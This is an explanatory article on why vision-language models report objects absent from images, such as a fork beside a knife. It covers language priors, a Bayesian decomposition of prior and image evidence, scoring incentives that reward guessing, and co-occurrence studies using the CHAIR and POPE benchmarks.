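# Language priors and visual grounding in vision-language models

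## How a vision-language model describes an image

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes an image and text as input and generates text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and answer questions about pictures. Sometimes the text includes an object that is not in the picture, an error researchers call object hallucination. The usual explanation is a language prior, which is a tendency acquired during training to produce some answers over others. This tendency can outweigh what the picture shows.

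A photograph shows a kitchen table with two plates, a knife and a glass of water, but no fork. When someone asks a model what is on the table, it answers that there are two plates, a knife and a fork. The model may have added the fork because forks usually go with knives, but whether that explanation is right depends on how the model got from the photograph to the word "fork".

### From patches to words

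Most current vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. *LRCP* (2026) and *BtsPruner* (2026), two papers on reducing the computation these models need, both treat this design as standard. The encoder divides the photograph into small patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In LLaVA-1.5, an older open model still used in many hallucination experiments, the encoder produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). The glass of water might cover dozens of patches, and the tip of the knife only one or two.

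The language model cannot use these vectors as they are. It represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a vector of 5,120 numbers in LLaVA-1.5. The projector converts each 1,024-number vector into one of 5,120 numbers. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original LLaVA, whose projector was a single matrix W that converted an encoder output Z into WZ. Later projectors are small neural networks, and some of them also condense the image. The projector in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) merges each two-by-two block of encoder features into one visual token.

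From there, the language model handles the picture much as it handles words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model in the same series, places the patch vectors in the language model's input like the vectors of any other tokens. The input for the kitchen photograph is one long sequence of vectors, some from the picture and some from the question. Qwen3-VL differs slightly in that it also feeds features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

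Suppose the answer so far reads "two plates, a knife and a". The language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If the logits were 3 for "fork", 2 for "glass" and 1 for "napkin", and we ignored all other tokens, the probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the input, and the model repeats the step for the next token.

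The probability of a whole answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ is therefore a product:

p(answer | image, question) = p(y₁ | image, question) × p(y₂ | image, question, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | image, question, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the image and on the text the model has already written. When the model reaches "fork", its input includes "a knife and a", and it could make a decent guess from those words alone.

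Suppose the invented scores above represent that guess, and a picture of a table with no fork lowers the logit of "fork" from 3 to 2.5. "Fork" is still the most likely word, at 55%, so greedy decoding chooses it. If the picture lowers the logit to 1 instead, "glass" becomes the most likely word, at 58%, but sampling still produces "fork" about one time in five. A model can therefore mention a fork that isn't there even when the picture affected the score.

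### Text first, pictures later

The language model has usually learned from a great deal of text before it receives its first image. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's language model Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion tokens. To turn it into Qwen3-VL, the team first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, and kept the other two parts frozen, so their internal numbers didn't change. Then it trained all three parts together on about 2.1 trillion more tokens, some of which were plain text.

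LLaVA followed the same order on a much smaller scale. Liu and colleagues started with a pretrained language model and encoder, trained the matrix W on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, and then trained W and the language model on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about pictures. A text-only version of GPT-4 or ChatGPT wrote these examples from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the pictures. Any plausible detail it added beyond the captions became part of the answer LLaVA was trained to give.

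Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes a current model that handles images, sound and video and still starts from a finished language model. Its developers froze the language model, fitted the encoders to it, and then trained everything together.

Some developers now include images from the start of training, an approach called early fusion or native multimodal training. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes a single network that learns from text and image patches together from the beginning, though its training score still measures only how well it predicts text. The label "native" can also mislead, since Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) applies it to a model built from a language model already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text.

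It is not settled how much the timing of images in training matters. Researchers at Meta and Oxford, in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), varied when images enter training and found that models that receive them late rely on language priors, an effect they named "vision laziness". In apparent contrast, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, found that with a fixed amount of data, models that received images late predicted captions better. However, that advantage shrank as models grew, and it brought no gain on vision benchmarks. Better caption prediction is also weak evidence that a model uses the image, because a model can improve at it by learning how captions are usually worded.

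### Priors and grounding

The false fork could come from the words or from the rest of the scene. A language prior is the model's preference among possible answers that comes from text and learned regularities rather than from the image. If the model favours "fork" after the words "a knife and a" when given no photograph, that preference is its language prior. A context prior is an expectation about an object based on the rest of the visible scene. Plates and a knife in the photograph make a fork likely, however the question is worded.

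If a researcher blanks out the photograph, the language prior remains, but the context prior disappears along with everything else in the picture. A model that writes "fork" only when it has the photograph may therefore still be guessing that there is a fork because the photograph shows plates.

Visual grounding means that an output depends on what the given image shows. Engineers, including the Qwen Team, also use the term more narrowly for the skill of marking where an object is in a picture. An output is ungrounded if the image does not support it, or if the model would have produced it without the image. The false fork is ungrounded for at least the first reason. It is also an object hallucination, which means naming or affirming an object that is absent from the image. Answering "yes" to "Is there a fork?" would be one too.

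It is not always easy to tell that an object is absent from a scene. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates objects that are definitely not in the image from objects whose presence the image cannot confirm. If a photo shows a bare tabletop and a closed kitchen drawer, there is definitely no fork on the table, but there may be one in the drawer.

A correct answer can be ungrounded too. If someone puts a real fork next to the knife and retakes the photograph, the model again answers "fork", this time correctly. But if it gives the same answer when a grey rectangle replaces the photograph, the correct answer is no evidence that the model used the picture. In a well-known example from *VQA* (2015), the paper behind a widely used set of questions about images, a system can answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana without any access to the picture,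 and will usually be right.

Removing the picture can fail to show that a model uses it. A model might write "fork" for both a grey rectangle and a table with a fork, but correctly leave it out for a table without one. This model uses the picture, even though it would also write "fork" without the picture. To find this out, an experimenter has to change the picture so that the right answer changes.

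### The claim and its two parts

Researchers have suspected that models answer from language since early work on visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about a picture. On the questions in *VQA*, the best network scored 57.75%, and a version that received only the question scored 50.39%. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reports a similar gap on another dataset, 19.43% with images and 17.15% without. People guessing without the pictures scored 40.81% and 7.86%, lower than the networks without images, which suggests that the networks had learned answer patterns specific to these datasets as well as some common sense. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the VQA questions that began "What sport is", as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) recounts. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, warned that models could use language to score well without any real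 understanding of the image. A year later Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested questions that were each paired with at least 25 different images. On 56% of these questions, one network gave the same answer for at least half the images. They added that this was in some sense correct behaviour, since the training objective rewards a network for capturing the statistics of its dataset. In 2017 researchers rebalanced the VQA data by pairing each question with two similar pictures that call for different answers. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, extended the suspicion to captions that name absent objects.

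The 2015 network chose from a list of 1,000 answers and learned which answer goes with which question from the dataset itself. A current model has also learned regularities from trillions of tokens of other text, and balancing the questions in one dataset does not remove them.

The current claim is partly about causes: models report absent objects because, in the training data, those objects often occurred with the visible ones or with the words already in the description. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) attributes object hallucination "often" to excessive reliance on language priors. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim in *When Language Overwrites Vision*. They argue that fitting image vectors to the language model's space introduces a linguistic bias that systematically overshadows visual detail. In some of their examples, a model given a picture of a dining table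 reports a person, a cup or a bottle that is not there.

But the hallucinated fork on the kitchen table has other possible causes. The encoder may have mistaken a reflection on the knife for tines, or the projector may have lost the detail that would have ruled out a fork. *Watch Closely* (2025) argues that the visual and language parts of a model each generate hallucinations. The roles of these parts also overlap. Developers commonly train the encoder to match pictures with their captions, so it too may have learned to associate forks with knives.

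The claim also holds that the influence of learned co-occurrence can be separated from the model's use of the image. This is difficult in a real network because vectors from the photograph and vectors from the words pass through the same layers and alter one another. In the invented logits, the two contributions were separate numbers, with the words adding 3 points and the picture subtracting half a point. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) start from this difficulty in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, noting that a model's success does not show whether it combined picture and text or relied on priors from one of them.

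Either part could be true without the other. Co-occurrence might lead the model to report an absent fork by changing how the network processes the patches around the knife, in which case there would be no separate prior to subtract. Or a researcher might remove the photograph, measure the model's preference for "fork", and find that such preferences do not predict which absent objects the model reports.

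## Theory: why training favours expected objects

Probability theory gives an exact form to the idea that a model's expectations compete with the picture. Let y be a possible answer, such as "fork". Given the text, there are two ways to write the probability that y is the answer and that the picture looks the way it does:

p(image | text) × p(y | text, image) = p(y | text) × p(image | text, y)

Dividing both sides by p(image | text) and taking logarithms gives

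log p(y | text, image) = log p(y | text) + log [p(image | text, y) / p(image | text)]

The left side is the model's score for the answer given the picture. The first term on the right is the language prior, which *Residual Decoding* (2026) describes as an average over all the images that could accompany the text. For a question about a kitchen table, it is the probability of "fork" averaged over all the tables people might photograph. The last term compares how likely this photograph is if the answer is "fork" with how likely it is overall. It is positive if the picture supports the answer, negative if it counts against the answer, and zero if it makes no difference.

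Vision-language models don't compute the probability of a photograph, but a researcher can still find the last term by running the model with and without the picture and subtracting one log-probability from the other. *Decomposed On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) calls this difference the visual information gain.

### The fork in numbers

Suppose that, before the model processes the picture, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of a fork being on the table. The picture shows no fork, and such a picture is ten times as likely when there is no fork as when there is one. The odds become 4 × 1/10 = 0.4, a probability of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, so the model should answer that there is no fork.

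Suppose the model gives the picture too little weight. This multiplies the image term in the formula by a number below 1, which is the same as raising the evidence to that power. With a power of 0.5, evidence of 10 to 1 shrinks to about 3.2 to 1. The odds of a fork become 4/3.2, the probability rises to about 0.56, and the model reports a fork.

| Invented case | Prior odds for a fork | Image evidence against | Weight on the evidence | Probability of a fork |
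|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture, full weight | 4 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Clear picture, half weight | 4 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Poor picture, full weight | 4 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Useless picture | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | any | 0.80 |

The two middle cases produce almost the same probability for different reasons. In one, the model extracts good evidence from the image but underuses it. In the other, it extracts little evidence but uses all of it. A better encoder or a sharper photograph would fix the second problem but might do little for the first.

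Data on errors alone can't show whether the visual evidence is weak or underweighted. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models pictures with sentences that were missing a word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". They scored each model's prior by comparing the probability of its text-only guess with that of the right word, so odds of 4 to 1 for a wrong guess would score 0.8. Across 2,839 items, higher scores went with fewer correct answers in all five models. The formula predicts this whether the evidence is weak or underweighted, because the picture has to outweigh a stronger prior.

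In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) measured the evidence and its weight separately. They used 2,765 questions, each with a picture that supported one answer and a passage that supported another, such as a photograph of a blue sky and a passage calling it grey. They recorded how strongly four open models preferred one answer over the other when given the question alone, the question with the passage, the question with the picture, and all three. The image evidence is the change in preference when the picture is added to the question alone. They then fitted the weights that best predicted the models' preferences when given all three.

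A weighted sum accounted for 80–86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth, Gemma 3. The weights on the image ranged from 0.59 to 0.93, so the 0.5 in the fork example is somewhat lower than any weight the researchers found. Some of this underweighting may come from noise in the measured evidence, which tends to pull a fitted weight towards zero. When the researchers fitted averages over many questions, the image weights moved close to 1 and some exceeded it.

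Differences in the strength of the evidence were larger. With clean inputs, the passage supplied on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the picture. Two models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, gave the picture more weight than the passage, yet Qwen3.5 still leaned towards the passage on one of the three datasets. Barua and colleagues conclude that what others had called "blind faith in text" results largely from stronger textual evidence.

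A language prior, though, is a learned preference rather than new information like a passage in the prompt. The researchers didn't vary the prior independently, but they did try giving it its own weight. That weight came out close to 1 in three models, higher than the image's weight, but at 0.53–0.66 in Qwen3.5, lower than the image's. So even among these four models, there is no single answer to whether the prior counts for too much.

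### Scoring that rewards a guess

A model can also extract the available evidence, weigh it correctly, and still report an absent fork because of how developers score answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about language models in general. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". For the poor picture in the table, where the probability of a fork is 0.57, answering "fork" earns 0.57 points on average, "no fork" earns 0.43, and "I can't tell" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth could give partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are therefore training them to guess.

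They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If t is 0.5, the deduction is one point and "fork" is still worth saying, since it scores 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14 on average. If t is 0.9, the deduction is nine points and "fork" scores about −3.3 on average, so the model should abstain.

The argument is stronger for direct questions than for descriptions. When someone asks for a description of the table, the model can leave out the fork without expressing any uncertainty. This omission lowers its score only if the scorer penalises missing objects.

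### When the expected object is the best answer

An answer that comes from a prior can be the best one available. Suppose the kitchen photograph is so dark that nothing is visible beside the plates. The picture is then equally likely with or without a fork, so the image term is zero and the probability of a fork stays at its prior value of 0.8. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) derives this limiting case and calls it "prior collapse". The name sounds like a malfunction, but if four in five such tables have a fork, a model that has to answer can't do better than "fork".

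Ordinary training also teaches a model to rely on what is usual when the picture doesn't determine the answer. The training objective penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Imagine 100 training photographs that are too dark to make out, 80 of which have captions mentioning a fork. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when the model gives "fork" a probability of 0.8. A model that ignored how often forks appear and gave "fork" a probability of 0.5 would have an average penalty of 0.69.

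Some false forks follow directly from this. With greedy decoding, the model reports a fork in all 100 photographs and is wrong in 20. With sampling, it reports a fork in about 16 of those 20, and it also misses about 16 of the 80 real ones. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result for pretraining. Even if the training text contains no errors, a well-calibrated model will produce false statements at a rate of at least roughly twice its error rate when used to sort valid statements from invalid ones. (A model is calibrated if, for example, the things it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out to be true 80% of the time.)

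A prior is useful only to the extent that it matches the pictures people send. Someone who asks "Is there a fork?" may be asking because they can't find one, so forks could be rarer in such photographs than in the training captions. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) addresses this mismatch by flattening the prior learned in training, on the assumption that the prior changes but the relation between texts and images stays the same. If we flattened the 4-to-1 odds to 2-to-1, the probability of a fork in the clear photograph would drop from 0.29 to 0.17.

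The encoder can also lose the relevant detail from a sharp photograph. For the language model, this is no different from a dark photograph, so falling back on the prior is still sensible, and any resulting error originates in the encoder.

### Expectations learned from text

A vision-language model can pick up expectations about forks at several stages of training. The first is text pretraining, where recipes, novels and shopping lists mention forks and knives together. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model learns about the visible world at this stage. They trained language models from scratch on selected kinds of text, then turned each into a vision-language model in the same way. The standard model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. They then added a vision encoder, trained a projector on a million captioned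 images, and trained the model on 3.5 million instruction examples, about 2 million of them with pictures. They tested the resulting models on 16 benchmarks.

Han and colleagues trained sixteen of the models on a single kind of text each. On "vision-centric" tasks, such as counting objects and judging spatial relations, the best of these were trained on text heavy in reasoning (code, mathematics, academic writing) or in visual description (writing about art and food). When they varied the mixture, adding reasoning text kept improving results until it made up 75% of the text, while the benefit of visual description levelled off quickly. The best mixture, with about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description, averaged 32.7% on the benchmarks, compared with 30.7% for the worst in that search. The researchers used only one random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point between neighbouring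 mixtures are weak evidence that one is better.

They argue that models acquire a perception prior and a reasoning prior from text, and that the two are only loosely connected. Across 105 models, scores on general questions about pictures correlated with scores on reading text and charts (0.37), and scores on knowledge questions correlated with scores on vision-centric tasks (0.33). Correlations between the two pairs were very weak or slightly negative. The correlations within each pair are modest, but other experiments also support the distinction. More reasoning text raised scores on reasoning-heavy tasks with all three vision encoders, whereas perception scores followed a different pattern with each encoder. Perception scores also fell most when they removed perception examples from the instruction data.

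A larger test compared two models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. The model trained on more reasoning text averaged 38.64% on the visual benchmarks, and the other averaged 37.32%. But the first model was also better at predicting text, so it may simply have been a better language model.

Han and colleagues use "prior" differently from the formula. They mean implicit knowledge that makes a model better at visual tasks, and they say it is not a Bayesian prior distribution. They didn't measure how strongly a model expects a fork next to a knife, but one of their experiments is closely related to the language prior. They first tuned the 7-billion-parameter models on questions about pictures with the pictures withheld, and then tuned them as usual. Average scores rose by about 0.9 points. Scores on knowledge questions rose by about two points, while scores on reading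 text and charts fell. Han and colleagues think the models had learned the format of the task and how to answer some questions without using the picture. They advise against making this method standard practice because it encourages hallucination.

### Expectations learned from pictures and captions

Later training adds expectations from captions and from questions about pictures. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, took 500 photographs from a dataset commonly used for training, covered one object in each with a black patch, and asked models whether the object was there. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "no" for 49% of the covered objects, though it recognised 95% of them in the original photographs. A bigger language model didn't reliably help. The smallest Qwen2-VL model answered correctly for 94% of the covered objects, and the largest for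 64%. Li and colleagues also report that models hallucinate more on images they trained on, which suggests that the image data itself added to the expectations. Still, the patch leaves the rest of the scene visible, so a wrong "yes" could come from a remembered photograph or from the surroundings.

In *Language Bias in LVLMs*, Chen and Li (2026) attribute this to the tuning process itself. They tracked how much more probable the training answers became during instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B, both with and without the picture, and the two curves were nearly identical. They found a similar pattern in direct preference optimisation, a later stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, where the preferred answers gained even more probability without the picture than with it. They take this as strong evidence that the improvement comes from text.

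In the formula, the change in the image term is the gain with the picture minus the gain without it. If the two gains are equal, tuning has raised the language prior of the training answers and left the image's contribution roughly unchanged. The higher prior doesn't have to reflect stronger expectations about objects such as forks. Before instruction tuning, these models mostly write short descriptive phrases. Learning to write full, polite sentences would make the training answers more probable with or without a picture, and most words in an answer don't name objects. When Chen and Li added a penalty that held the text-only probabilities near their starting values, the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell only from 54.7% to 52.2%. They attribute the small effect to the benchmark, and their human raters found larger improvements. The pattern was also weaker in the newer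 Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where preferred answers gained clearly more with the picture than without it.

The vision encoder learns expectations too. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) examines CLIP, an encoder whose training pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together. If forks often appear in pictures of set tables, this training pulls the vector for the table scene towards the vector for the word "fork". The paper finds that this bias remains even when the image contains only a background.

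This kind of expectation reaches the language model through the image vectors, so it belongs to the image term in the formula. We can split that term again into the evidence from the general scene and the evidence that the patches where a fork would lie add once we know the scene. Suppose the plates and knife favour a fork by 2 to 1, and the bare tabletop beside them counts against it by 20 to 1. Together they give the 10 to 1 against a fork in the original example. If the model loses the detail of the tabletop and keeps only the scene, the odds of a fork become 4 × 2 = 8 to 1. The photograph has then raised the probability of a fork from 0.80 to 0.89, even though there is no fork in it. This is the effect of the context prior, and researchers need pictures of objects in unexpected scenes to detect it.

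### What it would mean to separate the two

The formula is an identity that holds for any consistent set of probabilities, whatever mechanism produced them. Its separate terms for the language prior and the image therefore don't imply that the model separates the two. After joint training, the same parameters compute the answer with and without the picture, so changing them can alter both terms at once.

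It is also unclear which prior the formula refers to. The original language model and the finished vision-language model give different values of p(y | text), as Chen and Li's curves show. The finished model's value also depends on how a researcher removes the picture. *VLIS* (2023) notes that the exact value requires averaging over images. It considers training a separate text-only model or averaging over a sample of images, but settles for one black image and one white one. Suppose the original language model gives odds of 2 to 1 for a fork, an average over many table photographs gives 3 to 1, and the finished model with no picture gives 4 to 1. If the odds with the real photograph are 0.4 to 1, the image evidence against the fork is 5 to 1, 7.5 to 1 or 10 to 1, depending on which prior we choose.

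Researchers who speak of separating the prior from the image may have any of three goals in mind.

- Recognising an ungrounded output. An experimenter can test a particular answer by changing the picture, without looking inside the network.
- Dividing influence statistically over a dataset. The aim is to say how much of a model's behaviour, across many questions, goes with the text and how much with the image. The weights that Barua and colleagues fitted are one example, and the information decomposition by Xiu and colleagues is another. Such results describe a model's behaviour on a particular set of questions and may not explain any single false fork.
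- Editing one influence while leaving the other intact. The aim is to change the model so that it no longer expects a fork after "a knife and a", but still reports forks that are there and omits forks that aren't. Contrastive decoding, which compares scores with and without a usable image, adjusts the output and leaves the network as it was.

Success at one of these goals doesn't guarantee success at another. Barua and colleagues found that including an interaction between the passage and the picture barely improved their predictions, so the models behaved nearly as if they added two separate contributions. That doesn't mean the network contains two parts that someone could adjust separately. Editing may also have a drawback that the other goals don't. The association between knives and forks leads a model to report forks that aren't there, but it also helps the model recognise a real fork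 half hidden under a napkin.

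## Observation: do invented objects follow co-occurrence?

If a model learns from training to associate forks with knives, the absent objects it reports should mostly be ones that often appeared in its training data with the visible objects or with the words already written. Researchers have checked this by comparing models' errors with counts of objects and words. Most use MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined objects from 80 categories, such as person, fork and dining table, and wrote five captions for each photograph. Developers built many of the early instruction datasets for vision-language models from MSCOCO, so counts in it are a rough guide to what those models learned about pictures. The counts provide little information about what a language model learned from trillions of words of other text.

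### Comparing errors with two simpler models

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the standard measure of object hallucination in captions, called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). A program finds the words in a caption that refer to any of the 80 categories, using a list of synonyms that counts "player" as a person, for example. It then checks whether each object is in the picture and calculates two rates:

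CHAIRi = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

Suppose a model writes "a knife and a fork on a table" for one picture and "a bowl with a spoon" for another, and only the fork is absent. CHAIRi is then 1/5 and CHAIRs is 1/2. An object counts as present if the annotators outlined it or if any of the human captions mentions it. Using only one of these sources would make the rates too high, because the annotators didn't outline some objects, such as coffee tables, and people who write captions leave out much of what they can see.

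The captioning networks of 2018 learned from MSCOCO captions and wrote sentences of about nine words. Between 7.4% and 17.7% of their captions mentioned an absent object. For nearly every network, the most common absent object was a dining table, often mentioned after the words "sitting" or "top". The networks also tended to mention absent laptops in captions for pictures of cats and absent chairs in captions for pictures of dogs.

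To find out where these errors came from, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two simpler models. The image model received the visual features but no words, and estimated how likely each object was to be in the picture. The language model received the preceding words but no picture, and ranked the possible next words. One captioning network wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. The language model's top guesses for the last word were "fork", "spoon" and "bowl", while the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. This error agreed better with the language model's predictions than with the image model's.

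The researchers then removed parts of one captioning network step by step. The resulting versions mentioned an absent object in 10.8% to 25.7% of their captions. The more accurate versions tended to make errors consistent with the image model, while the less accurate ones tended to make errors consistent with the language model. In a separate test, one network's errors were more consistent with the language model early in training and with the image model later.

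These results are consistent with a language prior, but they don't show that the prior was too strong. The largest increase in errors, from 14.2% to 25.7% of captions, came when the network lost its detailed map of visual features. As the fork calculation showed, even a reasonable prior can determine the answer when visual evidence is weak. An error that matches a language model's prediction also may not have come from language. "Fork" follows "broccoli and a" in captions partly because forks lie next to food in photographs, so a network could make the same mistake based on the plate in the image.

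Rohrbach and colleagues also tested networks on combinations of objects that never appeared together in the training captions. For one of the better networks, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. This could be because the network added objects that usually appear with those in the image, or because unfamiliar combinations are harder to recognise.

### Changing the captions

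Errors could follow co-occurrence for reasons other than learned expectations. For example, forks might be easy to confuse with knives and also often lie next to them. A researcher can test this by changing how often forks and knives appear together in the training captions while keeping the pictures the same. If the errors then change, the shape of the forks can't be the reason, because the pictures didn't change.

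In *Let there be a clock on the beach*, Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) replaced objects in MSCOCO captions with other objects, turning "a person is playing with a dog" into "a fork is playing with a dog", for instance. A network trained only on pictures and false captions would learn to ignore the pictures, so they also gave the network a list of the objects in each picture and made the same replacement in the list. During training, the network received original and altered captions with equal probability. The most effective way to choose replacements was to keep a running count of object pairs and favour those that had been rare so far.

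They applied this method to two captioning networks, UpDown and AoA. The table shows the percentage of captions that mentioned an absent object.

| Training | UpDown | AoA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| With object lists | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| With object lists and altered captions | 5.9 | 6.2 |

The object lists account for most of the improvement. The altered captions helped more when the researchers supplied correct lists at test time instead of lists from an object detector. The rate then fell from 4.5% to 3.6% for UpDown and from 4.4% to 2.7% for AoA.

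Two further results make it doubtful that even these smaller gains came from changed expectations. Biten and colleagues had also removed adjectives from the altered captions. When they left the adjectives in, UpDown's rate was 6.5%, no better than with the lists alone. When they blanked out the lists at test time, leaving UpDown only visual features, the version trained on altered captions did slightly worse than the version trained without them (9.8% against 9.2%). They concluded that their training made the networks rely more on the lists and less on the visual features. If so, the altered captions may have done little to weaken the link between beaches and surfboards.

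### Which absent objects do models report?

Later studies returned to correlations, this time in models built on large language models. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave each description a co-occurrence score. They paired every hallucinated object a with every other object b in the same description and calculated

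captions that mention both a and b / (captions that mention a + captions that mention b)

The score is the sum over all these pairs. If 1,000 captions mentioned a fork, 800 mentioned a knife and 600 mentioned both, the pair would add 600/1,800, or about 0.33. A pair that always appeared together would add 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues found higher co-occurrence scores for descriptions with hallucinated objects than for descriptions without them. This is weak evidence because the formula almost guarantees the result. A description with no hallucinated objects has no pairs to add up, and each extra hallucinated object adds more. A fairer test would compare the absent objects a model reported with absent objects it could have reported but didn't. Zhou and colleagues also found that models assigned lower probabilities to hallucinated objects than to real ones when writing descriptions, so many of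 these errors look more like uncertain guesses than firm expectations.

To support the correlation, they proved that, in a simplified model of two objects, training on data in which the objects appear together less often reduces errors about the second object. But this model adds its score for the first object to its score for the second, so the theorem assumes that the first object makes the model more likely to predict the second.

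*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) counted which objects four models hallucinated. On average, the ten most common MSCOCO objects made up 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects in a picture. In pictures with a dining table, the ten objects that most often accompany dining tables made up 56% to 66%. If models picked absent objects at random, ten of the 80 categories would account for 12.5%. However, models also name common objects more often when they are present. A model that mentions chairs in half of its descriptions will make more mistakes about chairs than about toasters, even if it has learned no special connection between chairs and tables.

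The same researchers built a test called POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) that partly separates common objects from co-occurring ones. It asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" about 500 MSCOCO photographs. Each photograph comes with three questions about objects that are there and three about objects that aren't. POPE has three versions, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

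- Random: any absent objects.
- Popular: the absent objects that are most common in the whole dataset.
- Adversarial: the absent objects that most often appear with the objects in the photograph.

The difference between the random and popular versions shows the effect of object frequency. The difference between the popular and adversarial versions is a better but imperfect guide to the effect of co-occurrence, because common objects also often appear together.

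In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) ran POPE on 17 newer open models. The table gives the percentage of absent objects that some of the models wrongly identified as present, calculated from the two studies' published scores.

| Model | Tested by | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Li and colleagues | 27 | 46 | 50 |
| InstructBLIP | Li and colleagues | 16 | 31 | 45 |
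| InternVL2.5-26B | Neuhaus and Hein | 4 | 15 | 24 |
| Ovis2-8B | Neuhaus and Hein | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | Neuhaus and Hein | 1 | 3 | 4 |

All 17 newer models made the fewest errors on the random version and the most on the adversarial version. The gap varies a lot between models, partly because some answer "yes" more readily than others. InternVL2.5-26B recognised 93.5% of the objects labelled as present, and PaliGemma2-3B recognised 79.7%. In 2023, LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in every version, so its errors show almost nothing about which objects it was more likely to invent.

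### Objects that the annotators missed

POPE treats an object as absent if the annotators didn't outline it. This assumption is least safe for objects that often co-occur with others in the image. An overlooked fork is more likely to be on a dinner table than on a ski slope, and a model that correctly reports it will appear to hallucinate an object that co-occurs with plates.

Neuhaus and Hein had two people check the objects in all 500 photographs. In the random version, 0.3% of the objects labeled absent were actually present and another 1.3% were ambiguous, such as a teddy bear when the question was about a bear. In the adversarial version, 2.2% were present and 7.3% were ambiguous. Wrong or doubtful labels were about eight percentage points more common in the adversarial version. They could in principle explain why Ovis2-8B's error rate was about seven points higher on that version, but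 not all of the 20-point difference for InternVL2.5-26B.

Correcting the labels narrowed the differences, but models still wrongly reported likely objects more often than unlikely ones. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B wrongly answered "yes" to 7% of the questions about absent objects in the random version and 18% in the other two versions combined. For Ovis2-4B, one of the best models on the corrected test, the rates were 3% and 7%.

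Pascal VOC, another source of pictures for hallucination tests, also has this problem. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that most of its label errors are objects that nobody annotated, many of them small.

Label errors matter more as models improve. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that decides where in an image a model should look. When the system answered POPE questions from a single view of the image, 234 answers were wrong by the original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right and another 41 were dropped as ambiguous. That left 56 errors and an accuracy of 98.0% on the single-view questions. The original POPE is therefore no longer a good way to compare strong models.

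Progress on CHAIR is harder to judge because the task has changed. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) follows the now-standard practice of asking for detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, which give a model many more chances to make a mistake than the nine-word captions of 2018. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) report that 53% of descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned an absent object, compared with 37.8% for the newer Qwen2-VL-7B. Absent objects made up 13.9% of all the objects LLaVA mentioned and 6.6% of those Qwen2-VL mentioned. None of these tests included the strongest current models.

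### From objects to relations

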